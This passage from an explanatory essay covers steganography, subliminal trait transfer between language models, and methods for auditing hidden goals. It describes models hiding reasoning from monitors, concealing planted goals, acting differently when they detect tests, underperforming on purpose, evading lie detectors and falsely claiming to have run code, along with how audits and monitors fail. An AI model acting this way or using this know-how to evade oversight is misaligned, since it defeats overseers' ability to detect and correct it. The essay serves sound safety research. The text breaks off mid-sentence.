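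This calculation fails if the permitted information identifies the group completely. If every man needed 10 mg and every woman 5 mg, an observer could always guess the user's sex from the dose. The baseline would be 100%, and the chatbot could condescend to every woman without breaking the constraint. In that case, the tester should delete the dose and its explanation from each answer and require that observers guess the user's sex from the rest with no more than 50% accuracy.

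A chatbot can often avoid needing an exemption by giving both doses and explaining who should take which. This is also safer when the chatbot knows only the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues note that nobody can reliably infer a person's sex or race from a name, though they also see a case for personalizing some answers if users benefit on average. These two arguments conflict in restaurant recommendations, where ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to somebody with an Asian-sounding name. This task had unusually high ratings for racial stereotypes. It would be better to personalize answers using only what users have said about themselves, since anyone who wants an Asian restaurant can ask for one.

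Stories are a milder case, because a user may like having a main character of the same sex. A developer can allow this and still test whether the rest of the story reveals the user's sex, by giving every main character the same name and pronouns before an observer compares the stories. If the main characters in stories for women mostly become nurses and those in stories for men mostly become doctors, the observer can still tell whether a woman or a man asked.

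## Signals that ordinary observers cannot see

When a fresh observer can't tell a chatbot's replies to women from its replies to men, the replies may still contain information about the user's sex that this observer can't read. Cryptographers have studied how well a sender can hide information from such an observer using steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text so that other readers don't notice there is one.

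### The prisoners and the warden

In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) imagined two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter. Encryption doesn't help, because a coded letter shows the warden that they have something to hide, so their letters need to look like anybody else's. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons later explained that even detecting such a hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the cryptography behind it.

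The warden is an observer in the sense of an inference constraint, and the secret is whether a letter contains a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made the prisoners' aim exact by comparing two distributions, $P_C$ for ordinary letters and $P_S$ for letters that carry a message. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if

$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

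The sum is the relative entropy between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. (This ε is in bits, unlike the limits on accuracy in earlier sections.)

At ε = 0.1, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss at least $2^{-0.1}$, or about 93%, of the letters that carry messages. If the warden accepts some false accusations, a standard inequality between relative entropy and total variation still limits balanced accuracy on one letter to about 59%. But evidence accumulates across letters, and over 100 independent letters the minimum miss rate without false accusations falls from 93% to $2^{-10}$, about 0.1%.

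At ε = 0, the letters have the same distribution whether or not they carry a message, which is full independence. Bob can still read part of the escape plan in each letter because he has a secret key. A reader without the key, however clever, can learn nothing about any hidden message. In the template for a written constraint, Bob and this reader differ only in their background knowledge *K*.

The definition also depends on a correct description of ordinary letters. As Cachin points out, a well-encrypted letter looks like random bits, so it would be perfectly secure if prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow that.

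Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), criticized Cachin's construction for assuming that letters are equally likely to come in any order, whereas real letters depend on earlier ones. They also gave a definition for wardens with limited computing power. Their warden knows how ordinary letters are distributed, what Alice has already sent and what method she would use, and may even choose the messages for her to hide. Only the key is missing. Alice's letters either all carry those messages or are all ordinary, and the warden has to say which. The warden's advantage is

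$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{says "hidden"}\mid\text{hidden}]-\Pr[\text{says "hidden"}\mid\text{ordinary}]\bigr|$$

A method is secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient warden, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows. The warden's best balanced accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2, which for a secure method is 50% in practice.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods exist if Alice can draw as many samples of ordinary letters as she likes and if one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions easily but can't feasibly reverse them. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. Samples were hard to get in practice because a person can't write dozens of independent versions of the same letter. A language model can generate these versions, and it also supplies the exact probability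 of each next word.

### Marks that only a key-holder can read

Companies that build language models would like to mark the text their models write, so that they can recognize it later. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, proved that this is possible without any change that an ordinary observer could notice. If one-way functions exist, any language model can have a watermark with three properties:

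- No efficient observer without the key can tell the marked model from the original.
- Somebody with the key can recognize marked text, provided that the model had enough freedom in choosing its words.
- Text written without the key almost never triggers a false alarm.

The guarantee holds even for observers who can question the model as often as their computing time allows, choose each question based on earlier answers, and look up the original model's probability for every next word.

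The condition about freedom is unavoidable because if a model has only one possible answer, any change to it would be visible, so the answer can't carry a mark. Christ and colleagues also show that a user with fairly strong access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. Once a company publishes its key, anybody can detect the mark.

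Many watermarks don't meet this standard. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), any scheme that changes the distribution of a model's outputs is detectable, including several of the best-known ones. The paper also constructs an undetectable watermark that relies on a different unproven assumption.

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extended the result from a mark to an arbitrary hidden message. Suppose a chatbot company hides each user's sex in its salary advice for an advertiser who has the key. Without the key, replies that hide "woman" and replies that hide "man" are both indistinguishable from the original model's, and therefore from each other. A tester could train new observers on as many labeled replies as any real computer could process, and they would still guess the hidden word correctly only about 50% of the time. The advertiser would be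 right nearly every time.

So a classifier's failure can't show on its own that the text contains no hidden signal. An auditor who suspects that a skilled person has hidden something can't ignore that possibility. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot has picked up a stereotype by accident mostly can, because somebody has to build such a channel on purpose and share the key.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

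Language models can also pass information to each other through text in which nobody deliberately hid anything. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, and filter the teacher's outputs to remove anything undesirable. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can pick up the teacher's traits even from outputs unrelated to those traits. *Nature* published the research in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

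In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a GPT-4.1 model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that wasn't a plain list in a strict format, so no reference to owls could remain. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite.

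The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through math problems. Harmful behavior transferred in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of finding the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the lists. They put lists in a model's prompt as examples, instead of training on them, to see whether the model would pick up the trait. They also read many lists themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

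The student can be treated as another observer. The secret is the teacher's favorite animal, the outputs are the lists, and the student's guess is the animal it names. The observers that failed all read the lists as text. The student instead adjusted its weights to predict the numbers, starting from the same weights as the teacher. Those shared starting weights work somewhat like Bob's key. A limit on leakage that held for every observer in the tests would have failed for the student.

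### Why the student needs the same starting point

The effect usually disappeared when the student and teacher came from different base models. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model, but not those based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. According to the *Nature* paper, the effect therefore requires the two models to have the same base or "behaviourally matched" ones.

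Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, if both started from the same weights. The reason is easiest to see when the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the student has the starting weights θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where δ is a small change that made it love owls. On any input, their outputs differ by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A training step of size η then changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

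$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input was about owls, numbers or anything else. For a student with different starting weights, δ isn't a change in its own weights, so the argument doesn't apply. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network, which learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

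The theorem doesn't fully explain the owl experiment. It covers one small training step, while real training takes many, and the teacher in the experiment had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain the result by identifying a direction in the teacher's internal activations that accounts for the transfer of the trait. Training on data from a model pushed along this direction made students name cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing the direction's influence from the data stopped the transfer.

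Unlike with the undetectable watermark, no one has proved that other observers must fail to detect the signal in subliminal learning. Lists from an owl-loving teacher may differ statistically from ordinary ones, and a classifier trained on enough labeled lists might learn to separate them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions later studies that made progress on detection. One study looks for signals by averaging a model's internal representations over a whole dataset, much as an observer can combine thousands of weak hints about a chatbot's political stance.

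### Attempts to reproduce and prevent it

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the central result with little change to the original code. The effect's strength depended on the trait, task and model, and some models didn't show it. Giving the teacher fewer numbers to choose from made the effect stronger, even though this might seem to leave less room for a signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

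*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may become more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's, rather than the teacher's exact trait. If the teacher's favorite color is emerald, an auditor who checks only whether the student now says "emerald" could miss a shift towards another color. Other researchers found that the trait can disappear when the student's system prompt differs from the one used in training, so the wording of the test matters too.

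Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed the teacher. They trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers, but left certain numbers out of the training signal. Which numbers they left out changed the animal that the model named as its favorite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe. The note is preliminary, and Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works. If the result holds up, a person could not find the preference by studying the numbers, because their effect depends on the particular model that learns from them.

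Filtering and rewriting are unreliable defenses. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits survive faithful paraphrasing and can pass through text whose meaning contradicts them. It tests penalizing the student model for drifting from its original outputs. A developer can apply this penalty without knowing what the trait is, but it also makes it harder for the student to learn what it was supposed to.

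*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes two other methods. Inoculation prompting adds the instruction that caused the trait, such as "you love owls", to the student's training examples. The student can then match the teacher's outputs with less change to its own preferences. But the developer has to know the trait already. Consensus decoding works when there are several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry a trait. It hides the trait in the final output but doesn't stop a model from learning it from one of the datasets.

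The simplest precaution is to use a student and teacher with different base models. The *Nature* paper also recommends checking where training data and models came from, because behavior alone may not reveal what a model has inherited. A developer can learn from a record of the data's origin that an owl-loving teacher generated the numbers, even if no observer can detect that preference in them.

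### Detecting a message by its use

In all these cases, an auditor who looks for something odd in the text may fail. The classical approach also requires innocent text for comparison. Anwar and colleagues point out that nobody has this for a language model's written reasoning, because collecting it would require already knowing which examples hide something. They suggest looking instead at what readers do with the text, since a hidden message usually has a purpose. If Bob digs in the right place after reading a dull letter about the weather, the warden can suspect the letter without decoding it.

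Their method compares two readers. The receiver is the model that may know how to read the hidden content. In tests of a model's reasoning, it is usually the same model that wrote the text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both do the same task, with and without the text, and the auditor measures how much the text helps each one. The steganographic gap is

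$$\Delta=\underbrace{(\text{with text}-\text{without})}_{\text{receiver}}-\underbrace{(\text{with text}-\text{without})}_{\text{sentinel}}$$

Suppose both models answer 40% of a set of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 70% correctly and the sentinel 45%. The receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel gains 5, so the gap is 25 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 25/30, or 0.83, which means the sentinel gained 83% less from the text than the receiver did.

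Each gain is the V-information from the section on measurement, with accuracy as the score. Cachin's definition is a special case in which the task is to say whether a letter carries a message, and both answers are equally likely at first. The receiver knows the answer, so it gains 50 percentage points. A sentinel with unlimited computing power gains half the total variation distance (TV), by the formula for the best guess from one output. The normalized gap is therefore 1 − TV, which is 1 for perfectly secure steganography and 0 when the sentinel can always tell.

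### Testing the gap

Current models have only limited skill at steganography, so Anwar and colleagues created hidden reasoning themselves. As they disguised more of a model's reasoning from an equally capable sentinel, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also trained models to track coin flips using private codewords. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the codewords, 0.29 when it knew some, and about 0 when the sentinel was the receiver itself. Giving the sentinel more time to think reduced the gap because it worked out more of the codewords.

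In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to disguise its reasoning while it planted a secret trigger in a computer program. The task was to recover the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 saw more training examples, but it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. A model from the same family could evidently read some of what a stronger outsider couldn't, which resembles the owl result. An auditor who chooses only the most capable sentinel may therefore overlook one that can read more of the disguised reasoning.

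The gap also changes with the task. One kind of disguise affected words but left numbers readable. With this disguise, the gap was close to zero for answering math questions but much larger for finding remarks that showed the model knew it was being tested.

A text can leak a lot even when the gap is low. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide from the summary. In their artificial dataset, the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. The model learned not to mention nationality, but it described Welsh applicants in a positive tone and English applicants in a negative one. The tone revealed the decision to any capable reader, including an untrained copy of the model. That copy decided correctly from the summaries 88% of the time, as often as the trained model, so there was no positive gap.

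When asked to name the nationality instead, the trained model was right 44% of the time and the untrained one 46%. A tester who relied on that question would have found no leak. Yet nationality determined the correct decision, so anyone who read each predicted approval as "Welsh" and each rejection as "English" would have been right 88% of the time. For an inference constraint on nationality, the relevant figure is the accuracy of the best observer. The gap instead measures whether some readers get more out of the text than others.

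### Why rewriting the text is a weaker test

Anthropic has tested for hidden reasoning with another method, and Anwar and colleagues say it is the only leading developer to have published such tests. A separate model paraphrases the tested model's reasoning. Anthropic then trains one copy of an earlier version of the tested model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. If the two copies perform equally well, hidden content in the original reasoning probably wasn't helping.

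This works only if the paraphrase removes the hidden content and keeps everything else. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. They used six hiding methods, two for each row of the table. The figures are the receiver's accuracy on loan decisions. A reader who considers only the applicant's finances can reach about 70%.

| What carried the nationality | Original summary | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
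|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The light paraphrase removed only one of the six signals. The heavy one disrupted all the signals in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries, for instance by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. Neither removed a signal carried by the meaning, which any accurate paraphrase has to preserve. If one copy is trained on the original text and another on the paraphrase, and both do equally well, the original may have had no hidden content, or that content may have survived the paraphrase. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have lost useful facts rather than hidden content.

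The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points. But one of the largest gaps was partly due to a poor sentinel, which had trained on short summaries and handled long ones badly. Letting it rewrite each summary in its own style raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%, which would reduce that gap from 52 points to about 35. The researchers had also planted these signals and taught them to the receiver. A signal that emerges by itself in training may be fainter and easier to remove.

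### What the gap can miss

A positive gap may mean only that the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with highly capable sentinels is better evidence of hidden content.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The task may be unrelated to the message. For example, a watermark that identifies the company behind a text won't help anybody solve a math problem, so a test based on math problems can't detect it. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a hidden message can leave the gap at zero on all of them and still help the receiver with some other task. A message can also be useless during the test but useful later, if the receiver needs information that the auditor left out. And a receiver that waits until after the test to act on a message will show no gap.

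The intended reader may also fail to recover a message that is in the text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to hide short messages in 7,200 texts and then to recover them. In 168 cases the intended reader failed, although a separate program could reconstruct the message from the text.

A receiver that knows about the test could fail on purpose. It would look suspicious if it ignored the text, so it would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and for that it would need to know how well the sentinel does. An auditor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or by using several sentinels of different abilities.

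## Hidden goals: absence, concealment and audits

Suppose a company worries that its shopping assistant secretly favors one brand of headphones. It could write an inference constraint whose secret is whether the assistant has this goal, and train the assistant until no auditor can guess the secret better than chance. An assistant without the goal meets the constraint, but so does one that has the goal and hides it perfectly. Both earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favor removing the goal over hiding it.

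Requiring that an observer be unable to infer something works better for a user's group than for a model's hidden goal. If no observer can use salary advice to guess the user's sex, the advice doesn't depend on it. But a hidden goal can cause harm in conversations that no auditor reads, so an auditor's failure to find one is only as informative as the auditor's proven ability to find such goals.

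### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 10% of the models a company trains in a certain way end up with a hidden goal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model has one after an audit finds nothing is

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

where *p* is the chance before the audit, *d* is the audit's power (how often it finds a goal that is there), and *a* is how often it raises a false alarm.

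Suppose 100 of 1,000 such models have a hidden goal. If all 1,000 always pass a test, the chance that a model has a hidden goal is still 10% after it passes. An audit that finds 60% of hidden goals, with no false alarms, would catch 60 of the 100 models. The other 40 would be among the 940 with a clean result, so the chance for a model with a clean result would be about 4%. To lower that to 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of the hidden goals.

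False alarms barely change the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden goal. If the audit also flagged 10% of the models without one, that chance would rise from 4.3% to 4.7%. But 90 of the 150 models it flagged would have no hidden goal.

*Calibrating alignment evals* similarly argues that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the test catches 60% of failures or 99%. In the example here, a clean result from an audit with 99% power would leave only a 0.1% chance of a hidden goal.

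A second audit with 60% power would cut the 40 missed models to 16, and the chance of a hidden goal to 1.7%, if its misses were independent of the first audit's. If it missed the same 40, it would add nothing, so a different kind of audit is more useful than a repeat. Training a model to pass the audit can lower the audit's power. If the power fell from 60% to 10%, a clean result would leave the chance of a hidden goal at 9%, although the auditor's report would look the same.

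### When a model can recognize a test

In 2026 Santos-Grueiro proved that no finite set of behavioral tests can single out the aligned model, given three assumptions:

- The auditor sees the model's behavior only in a finite set of situations.
- The possible models include some whose behavior depends on a sign that somebody is testing them, such as a style of prompt that real users never write.
- At least two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

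The probability of any test record depends on the model only through its responses in the tested situations. If two models respond identically in those situations, each record has the same probability under both, so the records can't be used to tell the models apart, no matter how many times the same tests are repeated.

The third assumption already contains much of this conclusion. The argument for it is that large language models can follow so many different policies that any finite set of tests will fail to rule out several of them.

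The theorem doesn't imply that any existing model behaves this way. Tests are still useful because they rule out every model that would fail them. An auditor who has other grounds for thinking that test-recognizing models are rare can be fairly confident in a model that passes. The theorem covers only evidence from behavior, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who inspects the model's internals. However, Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem whether internal features can establish that a model is aligned.

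Santos-Grueiro also shows that a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use only as far as the model can tell the two apart. A simple version of this limit uses the total variation distance between tests and real conversations. If the best possible guess about whether a conversation is a test is right 55% of the time, that distance is 0.1, so no kind of misbehavior can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. Here the model is the observer and the secret is whether somebody is testing it, so a developer who makes tests realistic is enforcing an inference constraint against the model. Tests are hard to make fully realistic, because a situation that no test reproduces, such as access to a customer's actual bank account, is a sign that the conversation is real.

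### Audits of models with planted goals

To measure an audit's power, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to exploit reward models' biases and conceal that it was doing so. Auditors in such studies can question the model, analyze data, and examine the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams found the goal. All four examined the same model, and with so few teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

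Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. Combining two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess it produced 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with some of these tools.

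| Extra tool | What the agent could see | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies to its own messages | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model's continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Messages the model wrote when made to play the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Replies forced to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an auditing program | Accounts of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
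| Honesty steering | Replies while the tool pushed the model's internals toward honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote varied inputs for the three best tools. Without that help, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded on 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and whose training had penalized confessions directly. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If we use these rates as the audit's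 power in the earlier calculation, a clean result would leave a 5% chance of a hidden goal for the first group and an 8% chance for the second.

The true chances would probably be higher. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. A real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. All 56 models also had a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

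An audit's results also depend on what the auditor reads beforehand. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test how often coding models would cheat. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read the model's transcripts from a related benchmark. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this effect. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. An auditor who reports a power of 60% therefore has to say which setup it applies to.

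### Reading an intention from ordinary answers

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests an observer that sees only text. Amram told a small model, Olmo 3 7B, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to and should act helpful. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do after getting too much change from a cashier. Amram removed every answer that looked harmful or unusual.

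The observer was Olmo's base model. Amram put each answer after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and then after a neutral description. The score for answer *x* to question *q* is

$$\Lambda(x)=\log P(x\mid \text{harm description},q)-\log P(x\mid \text{neutral description},q)$$

This score, summed over 30 answers, separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, no better than guessing, when asked which assistant had written the same answers. The model that had written the answers scored 0.36. An auditor who relied on either classifier would have reported no trace of the intention in the answers.

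The method has two large limitations as an audit. The observer needs a description of the intention it is looking for, and the intention came from an instruction in the prompt, not from training. The signal can also be fragile. When Amram told models that loved owls or eagles not to mention their animal, the base model could no longer tell their written answers apart, though it could still distinguish their lists of numbers.

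### Looking inside and retraining

Other observers have access to the model itself. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a model's internal activations with those of four other models and look for features that the others can't account for. They planted three goals, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. They ran the search with three random seeds on each model, and the feature behind the planted goal ranked first every time.

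Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, retrain the model and watch how it learns. Their idea is that a model which already has a behavior in some rare situation needs less training to show it everywhere. The auditor picks a behavior to look for and trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples, changing only a small, random part of its adjustable numbers. The measure is

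$$R=\frac{\text{behavior score after training a fraction } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{behavior score after training all of them}}$$

A high *R* at a small *p*, compared with other models or other behaviors, suggests that the behavior was already there. Models won't differ if the auditor trains too few parameters, because none of them learns anything, or if the auditor trains all the parameters, because every model learns the behavior.

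Kane and colleagues first made five models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attempts to provoke the hidden behaviors, such as forcing the start of a reply, could not distinguish these models from models without them, but training 5% of the parameters could. This method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they came from, although Kane and colleagues had selected ones that showed their behavior clearly.

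They then tried two behaviors that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B writes as if distressed after several turns of conversation, and it learned to do so openly with a smaller share of its parameters trained than two other models needed. Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for this behavior, but zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in Qwen. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it requires the auditor to suspect the right behavior in advance.

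### Why planted goals may be easier to find

Researchers plant goals in models because they rarely know which goals a model has developed on its own. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that this makes naturally occurring misalignment hard to evaluate. If an auditor finds no hidden goal in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the auditor missed one.

A planted goal usually comes from a short, narrow round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations. A goal that developed gradually over months of varied training might be spread more widely. Wu and Che look for what sets one model apart from others, so their method could also miss a goal that all the compared models picked up from similar data.

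Planted goals are easy to describe, because someone had to describe them to plant them. A natural goal might be one that no auditor has a name for, and then neither Amram's method nor Kane and colleagues' could start. Auditors of planted goals also keep looking because they know there is something to find.

Some natural goals may be easier to find because no one has trained the model to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues had to add such training because many of their models readily confessed without it. The results on Gemma and Qwen are encouraging for the same reason, but other researchers had already discovered both behaviors, so the results don't show how often the method would find an unknown one.

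### Keeping detectors out of training

Rewarding a model for passing a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector, as the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates. A developer who wants to keep trusting a detector can leave it out of training.

When one of OpenAI's misalignment monitors flags something a model did in training, the model still gets its usual reward and the example stays in the data, according to Hochberg (2026) in *Fixed or just hidden?*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, from probes on the model's activations to investigative agents and human responders.

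Such a rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI also has a policy against grading a model's written reasoning during training, because the model might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. It later discovered that some training had graded the reasoning anyway. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models, but still gives a roughly 3% chance that the grading taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things.

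Choosing between versions of a model by their detector scores also favors versions that evade the detector. Hochberg therefore recommends a second monitor that plays no part in training or selection. If the first monitor catches a share *d* of concealed cheating, the independent one catches a larger share *d*′, and a share κ of all tasks involve concealed cheating, the independent monitor will flag more tasks by

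$$(d'-d)\,\kappa$$

For example, if 20% of tasks involve concealed cheating, and the first monitor catches 10% of it and the second 60%, the first will flag 2% of tasks and the second 12%. If training had removed the cheating, both would flag none. This comparison assumes that the monitors are equally good at catching open cheating and raise no false alarms. It also fails if the model's way of evading one monitor works on the other, and Hochberg cites experiments in which models trained against one probe also evaded others.

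A detector that never affects training can't directly improve the model, which is a drawback. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some signs of alignment are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that what a developer holds back determines how well they can still measure alignment. A detector can still help indirectly. If it reveals that a model cheats on a flawed coding test, the developer can fix the test so that cheating is no longer rewarded, whether or not anyone detects it.

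### Requiring that goals be recoverable

A developer could also reverse the constraint and require that a particular observer *can* find hidden goals. To check this, the developer plants goals in some copies of a model, leaves other copies alone, and has the observer say which goal each copy has, if any:

$$\Pr[f(M)=S]\;\ge\;1-\delta\qquad\text{for some observer } f \text{ in } V$$

Here *M* is the copy, *S* is its planted goal or "none", and δ is the error rate the developer will tolerate. A model that conceals its goal perfectly now fails the test, and so does an observer that reports a planted goal in every model.

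Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built an observer of this kind. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviors. Then they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights. When an auditor adds the adapter to any of these copies, that copy describes its own behavior. The auditor can also add the same adapter to a new copy whose behavior is unknown.

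With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the adapter's advantage may be small. The adapter also worked on models that secretly complied with harmful requests written in code. When a program summarized the adapter's reports as five guesses, it identified the hidden compliance 57.8% of the time.

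Results were weaker on a reconstruction of the model from the audit by Marks and colleagues. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 planted behaviors, compared with two without the adapter, but never the goal behind them, which was to please reward models. When the adapter was applied to two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, 33% of responses reported such behavior, compared with 15.8% of responses from models that didn't underperform deliberately.

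When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behavior after training the adapter, the adapter described it in 22% to 26% of responses. When the behavior was already in the model from which they made all the copies, the rate was 8% to 10%. A natural goal, one that arose in the original training, would also be in the model before it was copied. A developer who relied on recovery rates for newly planted goals would therefore overestimate the chance of finding a natural one.

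### Training models to report their goals

A developer can instead train the model to answer honestly when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. None of the exchanges involved hidden goals.

They then gave the model a secret task alongside its ordinary one and told it to keep the secret. For example, while booking flights for a conference, it had to choose American Airlines even when other airlines were far cheaper. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret task. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and made a false confession at most 1% of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the retrained model carried out its secret tasks as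 often as before. The secret was also written in its prompt, so it only had to repeat what it had read. A model might not be able to put a goal it acquired in training into words.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar method. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault carries no penalty. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

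This figure also counts cases in which the model behaved well, so it is not the miss rate needed for the Bayes calculation. The model failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and to 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI found that most failures came from genuine confusion, and it calls the method a proof of concept that reveals bad behavior but doesn't prevent it.

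Hochberg's mathematical model suggests when honest reports will win out. It concerns coding tasks that may be impossible, on which a model can cheat secretly or report that it can't succeed. Reporting replaces secret cheating if

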